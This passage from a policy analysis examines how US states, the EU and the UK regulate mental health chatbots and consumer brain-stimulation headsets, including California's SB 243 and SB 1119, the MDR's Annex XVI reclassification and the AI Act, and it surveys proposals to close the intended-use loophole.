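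The number of laws rose quickly in 2026. In August, the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* by Gluck and Fryc (2026) of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, covered 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. It listed new laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. For seven of the eleven, it lists a provision on therapy or health advice that either requires a disclaimer or limits what the chatbot may offer. Lawmakers now address therapy and health advice much more often than in the bills that Shumate and colleagues counted.

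Laws specifically about AI therapy are rarer. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* (2026) counted five states with such laws by April, after Idaho and Tennessee joined Illinois, Nevada and Utah. Missouri's legislature then sent its governor a bill that included a ban on AI therapy chatbots, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026).

Most state laws on AI companions define them more narrowly than California's does. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), they generally cover systems designed to simulate a continuing human relationship, and several cover only chatbots that also ask personal or emotional questions unprompted. Most exempt systems whose primary purpose is not companionship, so a general assistant can qualify. To fall outside the definition, a companion app would have to change its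 behaviour, for example by no longer asking how a user's day went, which is a bigger change than editing a web page. The duties are similar from state to state. Connecticut and Washington require hourly reminders for minors, and Georgia and Washington extend crisis protocols to eating disorders.

California added to its own law on 10 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119. The bill had passed the state Senate by 39 votes to none, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that it limits minors' time with chatbots and requires operators to have safety plans and to alert parents when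 a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies that fail to act could be liable. OpenAI supported the bill, which suggests that it expects ChatGPT to come under California's rules.

### Whether liability makes chatbots worse

In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, the law professor Jess Miers and the law student Ray Yeh argue that this kind of law will harm the people it should protect. They say no company can prevent every suicide, so a company that is liable for any conversation later linked to a death will protect itself. Its chatbot will recommend 988, the national crisis line, at the first sign of sadness, or end the conversation. Many people turn to a chatbot because they already know about the crisis line and don't want to call it. Some fear that a call will bring the police, and others feel their thoughts are too fleeting for a crisis service. An automatic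 referral can shame or frustrate them, and a conversation that ends abruptly can leave them worse off. Miers and Yeh note that one established method of suicide prevention builds trust and open dialogue before offering help.

They also point to social media, where companies under pressure from regulators hid or banned discussion of suicide, and people moved to places with less oversight. They suggest a liability shield like Section 230, the federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* supports the idea and adds that a shield could coexist with a ban on chatbots posing as licensed professionals.

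SB 243 is milder than this account suggests. It requires a referral only when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and it does not require companies to end the conversation. People can sue over injuries resulting from a breach of its rules, so an operator that followed its protocol would not be liable under SB 243 merely because a user later died. The wider liability that worries Miers and Yeh comes mainly from ordinary product liability law, under which families had sued Character Technologies before SB 243 existed.

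Miers and Yeh's point about incentives still holds. Under SB 243, a missed referral can cost a company $1,000 or more plus legal fees, while an unnecessary one costs it nothing, so a cautious lawyer would advise sending too many. Under SB 1119, a teenager who knows that a chatbot may alert a parent has a reason to hide suicidal thoughts from it, but some parents could save a child's life if they knew. Miers and Yeh offer no data on how chatbots' replies have changed under either law. The annual reports will show how many referrals companies issue, but not whether anyone called the hotline or felt better as a result.

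The comparison with Section 230 is also imperfect because that law protects websites from liability for other people's words, whereas a chatbot's replies come from the company's own model. A complete liability shield would remove a pressure that helped lead Character Technologies to close open-ended chat to minors. *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry*, from the Jed Foundation, a youth suicide prevention charity, asks companies to design for early intervention and to disable features such as streaks for young users. Companies would have less reason to do either if they faced no liability.

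Utah has taken a middle approach, giving companies a legal defence if they adopt certain safety measures and describe how licensed professionals took part in developing the chatbot. This rewards effort without excusing every company, but Aldhalimi notes that Utah never defined meaningful involvement, so a company could qualify with very little of it. A stricter version of the defence would answer much of the objection.

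A hotline rule works only if the chatbot recognises what the user means. Some of the chatbots in Clark's test missed a veiled reference to suicide, and a protocol triggered only by the word "suicide" would have missed it too. SB 243 requires operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, which may help, but it lets them choose the method.

### The federal attempt to override state laws

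In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order on a national AI policy framework. The order created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state laws that impede federal AI priorities. Colorado was the first state affected. The AI company xAI sued over the state's general AI law, and Manatt's *Q2 Health AI Tracker* (2026) lists the Justice Department's involvement in that case among the main federal actions of the spring. Colorado decided to replace the law with a weaker one. Aldhalimi expects the laws in Utah, New York and Nevada could face similar challenges, and that other states may hesitate to regulate.

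Aldhalimi argues that federal action cannot displace the states' traditional authority over who may practise a profession, which would help protect Illinois's law. California's law is a more natural target because it regulates a technology product sold nationwide. But the federal legislation planned in the order would not override state laws that protect children, so the parts of SB 243 and SB 1119 that deal with minors look safer than the rest.

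An executive order cannot by itself override a state law, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Gluck and Fryc reported in August 2026 that the House had passed the KIDS Act and that the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act had cleared committee in the Senate, but none of these chatbot bills had become law. Manatt also noted a June executive order and a proposed "Great American AI Act" as signs that the federal government might be more willing to write its own safety rules. As of December 2026, the federal effort to override state laws still consists of threatened lawsuits and unfinished legislation. The threat was enough to make Colorado retreat, but California passed SB 1119 despite it.

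## Europe's rules for brain stimulators and for chatbots

In the European Union, companies can still avoid the medical device rules for chatbots by making no medical claim, but they can no longer do so for brain stimulators. A tDCS headset sold for focus or calm must meet the rules for the highest risk class of medical device, while a chatbot sold for stress or companionship without a medical claim falls outside the rules.

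### Intended purpose and the Brain Products ruling

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), the EU's main law on medical devices, has applied since May 2021. Under the MDR, a product is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, treating or alleviating a disease. The "intended purpose" is the use that the manufacturer gives on the label, in the instructions, in promotional material and in its clinical evaluation (Antal, Ganho-Ávila and colleagues, 2024, *The consequences of the new European reclassification of non-invasive brain stimulation devices*).

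A company therefore cannot print a disclaimer on the box while advertising a cure on its website. But the definition leaves out a product's design and how customers use it, both of which the FDA used as evidence against WHOOP. A European regulator would find that evidence harder to use.

The Court of Justice of the European Union decided *Brain Products*, the leading case on the question, in November 2012. BioSemi sold a system that records the electrical activity of the brain. A competitor, Brain Products, asked the German courts to stop the sales because BioSemi had not certified the system as a medical device. BioSemi replied that the system was not for medical use. Brain Products relied on a literal reading of the law then in force, a 1993 directive. The directive included investigating "a physiological process" among the purposes that made a product a device, without saying that the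 investigation had to be medical.

The court held that a product for investigating a physiological process is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. It pointed out that some sports equipment also measures how organs work, and saw no justification for making the manufacturers of that equipment go through medical certification.

Europe thus adopted the narrow reading, which Wexler favours in American law, and the MDR kept it. The MDR's preamble adds that software for lifestyle and well-being purposes is not a medical device.

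### The list in Annex XVI

After *Brain Products*, a regulator could hardly interpret the definition of a medical device broadly enough to cover a focus headset. The EU's legislators instead listed certain products that must follow the MDR even though they aren't sold for a medical purpose. The list, Annex XVI, includes some contact lenses, skin lasers, equipment for removing fat and, in its sixth and last group, brain stimulators. Rethwilm, Litschel and colleagues explain in *From speculation to regulation* (2026) that companies had been able to sell hardware identical to a medical device for exercise or well-being and meet only general product safety rules.

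The Annex XVI entry for brain stimulators covers equipment that sends electrical currents or magnetic fields through the skull "to modify neuronal activity in the brain". The entry still applies if a seller changes the claim from "depression" to "focus", because it describes what the equipment does to the body. These products are not medical devices, but the MDR applies to them, according to a memorandum from the British device regulator (MHRA, 2023).

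Annex XVI had no effect until the European Commission issued detailed requirements for each group of products in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2346* (2022), which applied from 22 June 2023. That December, MDCG (2023), the coordination group of national device regulators, published guidance on which products the annex covers. Its examples include equipment for electrical stimulation "to enhance cognitive performance", which describes most consumer headsets on the American market.

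Annex XVI does not cover every brain stimulator. Cranial electrotherapy stimulators send a weak current through electrodes on the earlobes or temples, mainly to reach nerves outside the brain. Rethwilm and colleagues argue that these products fall outside Annex XVI because too little current enters the skull to change brain activity directly. If regulators agree, a company could use them to offer customers the same calm without falling under Annex XVI. Stimulators that people build themselves, for as little as €50, also remain unregulated, as Wexler had predicted.

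### What the highest risk class requires

The MDR sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Its rules for classifying powered devices refer to therapy or diagnosis, so they do not fit products without a medical purpose. Brain stimulators sold for wellness would have been in class I by default, where manufacturers mostly certify their own products. In July 2022, Belgium, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain asked the European Commission to change this, and its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2347* (2022) moved the stimulators to class III.

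The manufacturer of a class III device has to satisfy a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has approved to test and certify products. With few exceptions, the manufacturer also has to run a clinical investigation. According to official guidance that Antal and colleagues quote, a company generally cannot show that a wellness product is equivalent to a medical device if all the trials concern the medical device. On that reading, Flow could not bring the Halo to the European market based on its depression trial alone, even though that trial used an identical headset.

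The common requirements also guard against misuse at home by making manufacturers restrict the settings, build in automatic shut-off and provide alarms that warn of critical levels. The remaining risks should be temporary and should not require medical treatment to prevent lasting harm. A manufacturer that cannot meet this standard may try to justify an exception.

Rethwilm and colleagues object that the standard ignores probability, so a harm that occurs once in a million sessions counts as much against a product as a common one. For a medical device, the regulator could weigh that harm against the benefit to patients, but a wellness product has no medical benefit to weigh against it. This difference best explains the strictness, though it supports a low limit on risk more than an absolute one.

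The same stimulator can remain in class IIa, two steps lower, if it is sold for depression. A company that drops its medical claim therefore faces stricter rules in Europe but usually avoids review altogether in the United States. Samphire fits this pattern, with a medical label in Europe and a wellness label in the United States, though it has not said that the difference in classification was the reason.

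The Commission justified the new classes for lasers and fat-removal equipment partly by saying that they matched the classes of similar medical products. It did not say this about brain stimulators, because their new class did not match that of similar medical products.

### The evidence behind the classification

The Commission based the class III classification on "available scientific evidence" of twelve possible side effects, from skin irritation and headaches to seizures and "atypical brain development". It added that changes to brain activity can last a long time and that unintended effects "may be difficult to reverse".

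Rethwilm and colleagues traced the list to its sources. The six governments had cited five publications on brain stimulation, none of them a safety study. All twelve side effects appear, in nearly the same order, in two related papers by the ethicist Hannah Maslen and colleagues on how to regulate devices for cognitive enhancement. Those papers covered several technologies, and somebody merged the risks of each into one list. Only five of the twelve effects are linked in the five sources to the kinds of stimulation that Annex XVI covers. Fatigue and irritability, for example, came from a passage on neurofeedback, a training method that sends no current into the head.

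The most alarming item, atypical brain development, has the weakest basis. Maslen's team cited a paper on how injuries, not stimulation, affect a child's growing brain. Antal and colleagues found very similar wording in a speculative 2012 essay about what badly designed stimulation might do to children.

This weakens the Commission's reasoning more than the list itself. Headaches and skin irritation are real side effects of tDCS, even though the governments cited the wrong evidence for them, and magnetic stimulation occasionally causes seizures. But Antal and colleagues report that nobody has documented a seizure caused by weak electrical stimulation. The regulation lists seizures without distinguishing between the two technologies, although ordinary consumers buy only the electrical kind, since a magnetic stimulator costs €80,000 or more.

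Rethwilm and colleagues also compare brain stimulators with MRI scanners, which can injure people badly but are only in class IIa because hospitals control their use. The comparison helps researchers who use stimulators in laboratories, but it applies less well to a headset used at home, where no trained operator checks who is using it.

### Costs, withdrawals and research

Antal and colleagues asked researchers, clinicians, patients and manufacturers about the effects of the rules. They estimate that a German study centre needs about €70,000 to cover the regulatory costs of a study with 60 participants. Much of this cost of doing device research under the MDR would exist without the change of class. Certifying a headset for sale would presumably cost far more, because it requires a clinical investigation and a notified body's review, but they give no figure for that.

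Rethwilm and colleagues warn that companies may withdraw their stimulators or never certify them. As evidence, they cite devices for rare diseases and for children with heart conditions, whose manufacturers say new certificates cost more than the small markets are worth. They do not name a consumer headset that has disappeared for this reason. The European Commission's *Medical Devices regulations* page lists a June 2023 amendment to the transitional rules for Annex XVI products, which may have given the makers of some headsets already on sale more time to comply.

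The harm to research is better documented. One institution's ethics committee read the regulation's list of side effects and suspended all decisions on brain stimulation studies, even those that used medical devices, which the new class did not cover. Antal and colleagues describe ethics committees outside medical schools, such as those in psychology departments, that no longer want to consider such projects.

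Few of the critics want to restore the old loophole. The European Society for Brain Stimulation, a professional association, agrees that every stimulator should have medical device certification, but wants them placed in class IIa. Rethwilm and colleagues favour separate rules for consumers, commercial wellness centres and researchers, with the strictest for consumers. Antal and colleagues, who include employees of companies that make stimulators, say everyone involved agrees on limiting unregulated enhancement.

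Some users want tighter rules as well. *Stakeholder perspectives on non-invasive brain stimulation* (Maier, Ramasawmy and colleagues, 2024) describes workshops with 91 people, including patients, students and manufacturers. The students wanted stricter regulation to keep unsafe and ineffective products off the market, and many wanted to limit the use of stimulation to trained professionals. The home users also asked for stronger regulation and thought it wrong to use unregulated devices from unknown suppliers. Only four home users took part, all treating their own depression, other mental problems or pain, so their views are weak evidence of what people who buy a headset for gaming want.

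### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In January 2023 PlatoScience, a Danish maker of stimulators, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. The company objected that the regulation presented the risks as inherent in the technology, and said certifiers and ethics boards had begun to cite those risks against medical products and research. It said it was not trying to change the class of non-medical stimulators.

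The European Ombudsman's *Proposal for a solution on the decision of the European Commission* found that the Commission had checked whether the governments' sources supported their request, but not whether better or newer evidence contradicted them. Most of the sources dated from 2013 and 2014, while the MDR requires "new scientific evidence" to change a device's class. The Commission had published its draft within two weeks of receiving the request, then collected comments for four weeks during the summer holidays without disclosing the sources. Of the 21 responses it received, the four about brain stimulators were all highly critical, but the Commission did not change the draft.

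The European Commission argued that it is not a scientific body and had relied on national experts, and that it had to consider every possible risk because people use these products without a health professional. It nevertheless agreed to a review, promising to ask its Scientific Committee on Health, Environmental and Emerging Risks (SCHEER) for an opinion and then decide whether to act. The European Ombudsman's *Commission agrees to Ombudsman proposal to verify evidence* (2024) records the case as closed on 25 April 2024 with a "solution achieved". An Ombudsman cannot annul a law, so the class III classification stayed in force throughout.

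SCHEER evaluated 907 sources, and the European Commission took comments on its preliminary opinion from December 2025 to 2 February 2026. According to the Commission's *Public consultation* notice, there is strong evidence that magnetic and electrical stimulation are safe under professional supervision and current safety guidelines. However, information about non-medical use is limited, and SCHEER is concerned about people using do-it-yourself tDCS devices at home without supervision.

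SCHEER found no support for the claim about brain development, which suggests that the Commission should at least correct its list. SCHEER did not settle whether frequent, long-term use of consumer headsets is safe. In August 2026 Rethwilm and colleagues still described SCHEER's opinion as preliminary and expected any correction to take a long time.

### The revision proposed in December 2025

The Commission could lower the class of brain stimulators without new legislation by replacing its own 2022 regulation. It has also proposed a wider revision of the MDR in its *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (16 December 2025). The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* traces the proposal to an evaluation of the existing law that began in 2024. The proposal's general aim is to reduce the burden on manufacturers.

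Stimulator companies are unlikely to gain much from the proposed changes to the rules on risk classes, which Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* calls modest. The article also describes the revised conditions for relying on another product's clinical data as still demanding, which matters for any company that hopes to avoid running its own trial.

The proposal is not yet law. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text. Member state governments have their own position, which TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* criticises for reducing independent checks. TÜV-Verband represents German testing organisations, which earn money from these checks but also see the products' faults first-hand.

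### Chatbots under the Medical Device Regulation

No entry in Annex XVI covers software that talks to people. Under *Brain Products*, a chatbot is a medical device in the EU only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. The MDR's preamble includes a sentence about well-being software that companies such as Slingshot and Earkick can use to argue that their chatbots are not medical devices. Gennari and Palmieri conclude that in doubtful cases both European and American law rely on the manufacturer's stated use.

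Gennari and Palmieri see a "functional–formal mismatch", in which a product that is formally non-medical does much of what mental health care does. They add that Europeans have reasons to use chatbots even in countries with universal health insurance, including long waiting lists, too few professionals and stigma.

If the company does claim that its chatbot treats depression, the chatbot is strictly regulated. Under the MDR's Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or therapy is in class IIa, or in class IIb or III if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. The December 2025 proposal would keep almost all medical software in at least class IIa. One example in the official guidance is close to a therapy-style chatbot. It puts cognitive therapy software in class III if the software assesses a patient's depression and adapts the treatment itself, but in class IIa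 if a specialist chooses the therapy based on the software's results.

The MDR allows the Commission to include chatbots without a new law, by adding them to Annex XVI as a group of products that have no medical purpose but resemble medical devices in their characteristics and risks. An entry for chatbots would be harder to write than the one for stimulators, because it would have to distinguish conversations that resemble therapy from those that do not, and a general-purpose assistant produces both.

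### High-risk AI depends on the same question

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, might have been expected to regulate chatbots whatever their makers call them. Its strictest duties for products on the market apply to "high-risk" systems, whose providers must manage risks, control data quality, keep records, allow for human oversight and test for accuracy.

The AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and an outside body must check the product. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) is on the list. A chatbot sold to treat depression is in class IIa or higher, so a notified body must check it, and it is therefore high-risk. The same chatbot sold for stress is not a medical device, so no notified body checks it and this rule does not make it high-risk. The company's description of its product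 therefore decides how both laws treat it.

| What the company sells | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Headset for depression | Needs FDA approval, as Flow's did | Usually class IIa or IIb; a notified body checks it |
| Headset for focus or calm | Sold without review in practice | Class III; a notified body checks it |
| Chatbot to treat depression | Device; needs FDA authorisation | At least class IIa, and high-risk under the AI Act |
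| Chatbot for managing stress | Not a device, by statute | Not a device, and not high-risk as a product |

A system can also be high-risk if people use it for a purpose listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as hiring, grading students or assessing creditworthiness. The list includes emotion recognition but not companionship or emotional support. The act defines emotion recognition as inferring someone's emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A companion chatbot that infers a user's mood from their tone of voice on a phone call could qualify, but one that infers it from typed messages would not.

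Under Article 6(3), the provider of a listed system can also avoid high-risk status by judging that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a person's assessment. The provider has to document its reasoning, and an authority can later disagree. As with intended purpose, the company makes the initial classification of its own product. The exception would be hard to apply to a voice companion, because a listed system that profiles people always remains high-risk, and a companion that builds up a picture of its user's moods and habits is probably profiling. The exception does not cover medical chatbots, whose high-risk status comes from device law.

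### What the rest of the AI Act can reach

Some parts of the AI Act apply regardless of how a company describes its chatbot. Since August 2026, providers have had to design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. California's SB 243 has a similar rule, but it also requires operators to have a procedure for users with suicidal thoughts, which the AI Act does not.

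Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour through purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. In both cases, the ban applies only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It covers systems with the "objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, so good intentions are not a defence. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that exploits people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

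The ban suits such cases better than the failures Clark found. When a chatbot encouraged a depressed girl to stay in her room for a month, it was agreeing with her. A regulator would have trouble showing that agreement is a manipulative technique, or that it changed a decision she had already made. Her age might bring the case under the rule on vulnerability, but someone would still have to prove that the product exploited that vulnerability. An adult who is merely lonely may not count as vulnerable.

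The rules for general-purpose models apply to companies such as OpenAI, whose models serve many purposes, whether or not anyone makes a medical claim. All these companies must give documentation to the developers who build on their models. Those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including risks to public health, and report serious incidents. A user's death linked to a chatbot could be such an incident. In contrast, an American company that sells a general assistant does not have to report such a death to the FDA. The European duty concerns large-scale risks, however. The code of practice that helps companies comply lists "harmful manipulation" among the main risks, but describes it as influencing large populations or powerful decision-makers, which is a poor description of one user's growing dependence on a companion. When a small company builds a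 wellness app on someone else's model, these duties usually fall on the model's supplier.

National authorities have also used data protection law. In February 2023 Italy's regulator ordered Luka, the maker of Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people, and in 2025 it fined the company €5 million. The regulator could act without deciding whether the chatbot was a medical device. But data protection authorities oversee how companies collect and use personal data, and have no power to assess the quality of a chatbot's advice.

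### The simplification package of 2026

The EU softened the AI Act before most of its duties for high-risk AI took effect. Member governments gave final approval to the amendments in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). *IA : que prévoit l'accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?* (Wery, 2026) lists later deadlines, simpler rules, less double regulation and a ban on sexual deepfakes as the main elements of the deal. The Commission originally proposed delaying the duties for AI in products such as medical devices until August 2028 at the latest.

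The delay benefits only companies that declare a medical purpose. Replika and Ash had no high-risk duties to postpone, unless they infer emotions from a user's voice. The ban on deepfakes may affect companion apps that generate sexual images, but it does not affect how companions respond to people in distress.

According to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025), the Commission also wants to move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, a change that depends on the MDR proposal. The act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to products in Section B, so the EU would have to write them into device law, at whatever level of detail it chose. A company with a medical chatbot would then mainly have to follow one set of rules.

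Anyone worried about unsafe medical AI has reason to be wary of this. It might still help with the loophole, because companies would have less to gain from dropping honest medical claims if those claims cost less to make, but the effect would probably be small. A chatbot maker that calls its product medical would still need a notified body and clinical evidence, while a competitor with a wellness label needs neither.

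### The United Kingdom

The EU's 2022 rules on brain stimulators do not apply in Great Britain, though the MDR does apply in Northern Ireland. In February 2025 the British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), published guidance on when digital mental health products are medical devices. The guidance considers what a product does as well as what its maker intends, so an app that only displays a self-help leaflet is unlikely to qualify, even if the leaflet is about depression. This extra condition excludes simple products but does not bring in a sophisticated chatbot whose maker denies any medical purpose. For brain stimulators, British official bodies have favoured the European approach. A 2021 MHRA consultation proposed extending device law to a list of non-medical products much like Annex XVI. In 2022 the Regulatory Horizons Council, which advises the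 government on new technology, recommended regulating stimulators as medical devices whatever their purpose, but did not say that all of them should be in the highest class.

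## Proposals to close the intended-use loophole

Britain's Regulatory Horizons Council wanted to regulate brain stimulators whatever their makers say they are for. Lawyers, doctors and legislators have suggested other ways to deal with companies that stay out of device law by choosing their words carefully. Most of the suggestions fall into five groups:

- **Present powers:** the FDA treats a product's design and known use as evidence of intended use.
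- **Functional test:** regulators classify a chatbot partly by what it does and how people foreseeably use it.
- **Listing:** the law names risky types of product and regulates them whatever their makers claim.
- **Light duties:** wellness products stay free of premarket review, but their makers have to notify a regulator and report injuries.
- **Other laws:** device law stays as it is, and consumer protection, licensing and liability deal with the harm.

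Some people support more than one of these proposals. How well each would work depends on the product, and four kinds of product show most of the differences: a headset sold for focus, such as the Halo; a therapy-style chatbot sold as a wellness app, such as Ash; a companion persona on an entertainment platform; and a general assistant, such as ChatGPT.

### Using the FDA's present powers

The FDA could look past a company's claims without a new law, as it did with WHOOP's blood pressure feature. In an essay for the Petrie-Flom Center, Martin and Peile say they want the agency to do the same with ChatGPT Health. Chris Robertson, a law professor at Boston University, takes that view of chatbots in general. He told Law360 that the FDA is giving companies "carte blanche", although Congress has made the agency's authority clear.

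The FDA could pick one app and gather evidence on it, which might include the questions the app asks new users, the conversations its developers trained it on, and any symptom scores it collects. The agency would then send a warning letter and wait for the company to change the product or go to court. Single cases like this can lead to policy. Covington points out that the FDA accepted the first plans for updating AI devices after release as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised such plans.

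The FDA's strongest case would be against the headset, because the agency already regulates identical hardware in its highest risk class. It would still have to persuade a court that promising better focus is a claim about a function of the body.

The FDA's case against a wellness app would depend on what the app does. If it scores users on the Patient Health Questionnaire, a standard measure of depression, the agency could argue much as it did about WHOOP, since doctors use the same score. The agency would have little basis for a case against an app that only discusses a user's bad week at work.

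The FDA looks for the intent of the people legally responsible for a product's labelling, but on Character.AI users write the descriptions of the characters they create. The company could say that a description such as "Doctor of psychiatry" was not its own claim. The FDA could answer that the company hosts the description and profits from it, but that argument works only for personas that pose as clinicians. With ChatGPT, the agency would still face a product with no fixed use.

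### Gennari and Palmieri's functional test

Gennari and Palmieri would keep the maker's declared purpose as evidence, but it would no longer settle the matter when a chatbot's functions clearly point towards health. They offer five indicators:

1. **Mental health content:** the chatbot responds to messages about distress, anxiety, depression, trauma or self-harm with tailored guidance, reassurance or suggestions.
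2. **Therapy-like engagement:** it holds sustained conversations that resemble counselling, for example by reframing thoughts or teaching coping strategies.
3. **Personalisation and continuity:** it adapts to earlier conversations, personal data or the user's inferred state of mind, and so builds a relationship.
4. **Foreseeable reliance:** people can be expected to use it instead of professional support, or alongside it, especially where care is scarce.
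5. **Vulnerable users:** minors or people in psychological distress use it, or are likely to.

When a chatbot meets a combination of the five indicators, a regulator would presume that it needs health-related scrutiny, including assessment as a medical device where appropriate. Gennari and Palmieri describe the indicators as converging, so a chatbot need not meet all five. They don't say how many are enough or what evidence would rebut the presumption.

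They justify the test by comparing a chatbot with a friend who happens to be a therapist. Both people can usually tell when a conversation with such a friend becomes professional. A chatbot can move from small talk to something like counselling without any such signal, and without the safeguards of professional care.

Ash would probably meet all five indicators. A persona described as a kind friend would meet most of them, depending on how it responds to distress. But ChatGPT arguably meets all five too. It gives tailored answers to people in distress, can reframe their thoughts on request and remembers them, and OpenAI knows that many people ask about their health when clinics are closed. Gennari and Palmieri intend some of this, since they count general assistants among the systems that can act as companions. However, they also write that companions with no medical function should not have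 to become medical devices. The indicators do little to distinguish these companions from medical ones, because lonely people will foreseeably rely on almost any chatbot that answers them warmly.

Gennari and Palmieri themselves say that an AI companion that counts as a medical device in the EU belongs in class III if death cannot be ruled out. A company could therefore go from no review to the strictest kind because a regulator weighed five indicators differently.

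For Europe, Gennari and Palmieri suggest that a national court could ask the Court of Justice to adopt the indicators when it interprets "intended purpose". The answer would bind national courts, but somebody would first have to bring a suitable case, and the judges would have to move away from *Brain Products*. In the meantime, they propose that the Commission treat companions as general-purpose AI with systemic risk. They first list the extra duties that come with this label, but later write that there are none. For the United States, they ask regulators to pay more attention to what chatbots produce, but do not name a legal route.

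The indicators don't apply to headsets, which don't converse with users. A functional rule is easier to write for headsets because engineers can measure whether a device passes current through the skull.

Taposh Dutta Roy works on AI at the health provider Kaiser Permanente but wrote *We Need Political Philosophy for Mental Health Chatbots* (2026) in a personal capacity. The paper proposes sorting mental health chatbots by four functions: wellness journaling, structured self-help, clinical triage and therapy-like intervention. Dutta Roy would require more evidence and oversight as a product moves towards emotional dependence, crisis response or treatment advice. This would avoid a single cutoff between full regulation and none. But one chatbot can perform all four functions in an evening, so regulators would have to decide whether to judge it by its usual behaviour or its riskiest.

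The American Medical Association's John Whyte similarly told lawmakers in April 2026 that regulatory status should depend on a technology's function and not solely on marketing claims, and that simple disclaimers should not be enough to escape review (AMA, 2026). The association asked Congress to prohibit chatbots from diagnosing or treating mental health conditions without regulatory review. Medical Economics' *AMA presses Congress for guardrails on AI chatbots* (2026) says this review would be triggered by output that works as clinical care rather than general information. Healthcare Dive reported that the association also wants Congress to have the FDA clarify which AI tools are wellness products. Doctors have a professional interest in where this line falls, though Whyte's point about disclaimers agrees with the FDA's position in the WHOOP case.

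### Listing products whatever their claims

The EU's Annex XVI regulates brain stimulators by what they do to the body, and Congress has taken the same approach once in American device law. In the early 2000s the FDA regarded coloured contact lenses that did not correct vision as cosmetics if their sellers made no medical claims. In 2005 Congress declared all contact lenses to be devices, regardless of what their sellers claimed.

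Congress could pass a one-sentence law classifying neurostimulators as medical devices whatever they are sold for, as it did for contact lenses. The FDA could act alone by changing an example in its wellness policy, so that a neurostimulation product sold for any purpose, not only for memory, fails the low-risk test. Sellers would then lose the policy's protection, but they could still argue in court that a focus headset is not a medical device, which the law would prevent. Neither change would affect home-built stimulators, and the wording would have to settle whether to include products that clip to the ears.

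Chatbots are much harder to list. A definition as broad as California's would cover ChatGPT, while the narrower definitions in most other states would exclude it. Stanford HAI (2025), in a comment to the FDA by scholars from Stanford, the University of Texas at Austin and Carnegie Mellon, suggests legally requiring companies to designate a separate "therapy" version of a general chatbot, designed for safety as well as engagement. Regulators could then examine a product with a definite use.

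The weakness of a separate therapy version is that people might not use it. Testers of ChatGPT Health held most of their health conversations outside the section built for that purpose. A company could have its general assistant transfer users to the therapy version when a conversation turns to distress, but that works only if the assistant recognises distress. The scholars expect people to keep using chatbots for mental health whatever the rules are, so they aim to reduce harm rather than end the practice.

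Regulators would also need a way to test whatever they listed. The Stanford group wrote in December 2025 that no benchmark was good enough to certify a model as a therapist, and that benchmarks measure how a model behaves, not how patients fare. They want a trusted outside evaluator modelled on the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests facial recognition systems that companies submit. They also want companies to give researchers access to the version the public uses, which can differ from the one offered to software developers. Until such tests exist, requiring proof of safety for a listing would amount to a ban for most companies.

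### Light duties for wellness products

Under a lighter regime, a company could still sell a wellness product without review, but it would have to notify a regulator of the product, perhaps print a standard notice, and report serious injuries. Dutta Roy wants harmful events monitored after release, as they are for medicines. The Stanford HAI group calls California's annual reports on crisis referrals a step in the right direction, but wants all companies to report in the same format and academics to have access to the data they submit.

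American law already requires injury reports for some less intimate products. Under a 2022 cosmetics law, a company that sells face cream must report serious injuries to the FDA, but a company that sells a wellness headset does not have to.

The FDA could require headset makers to register and report injuries without an act of Congress. Under its wellness policy, it does not enforce any of the device requirements, but it could start enforcing these two while still waiving premarket review. If it also asked for sales figures, as it does with Flow's depression headset, it could work out how common burns are.

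The FDA could not do this for wellness software, because Congress has removed that software from its device authority. A duty that applies only to products with wellness claims would also miss the personas that Character Technologies sells as entertainment, so coverage would again depend on how a company describes its product. To cover them, the duty would have to apply to chatbots based on what they do, as California's does.

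A low reporting threshold would produce too many reports about general assistants. OpenAI's estimate implies that about 1.2 million people a week have conversations with signs of suicidal planning, while the FDA receives roughly two million reports a year about all medical devices. A workable rule would cover only deaths and serious injuries that a company has reason to connect with its chatbot, but a company often cannot learn what happened after a conversation ended.

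### What happened with dietary supplements

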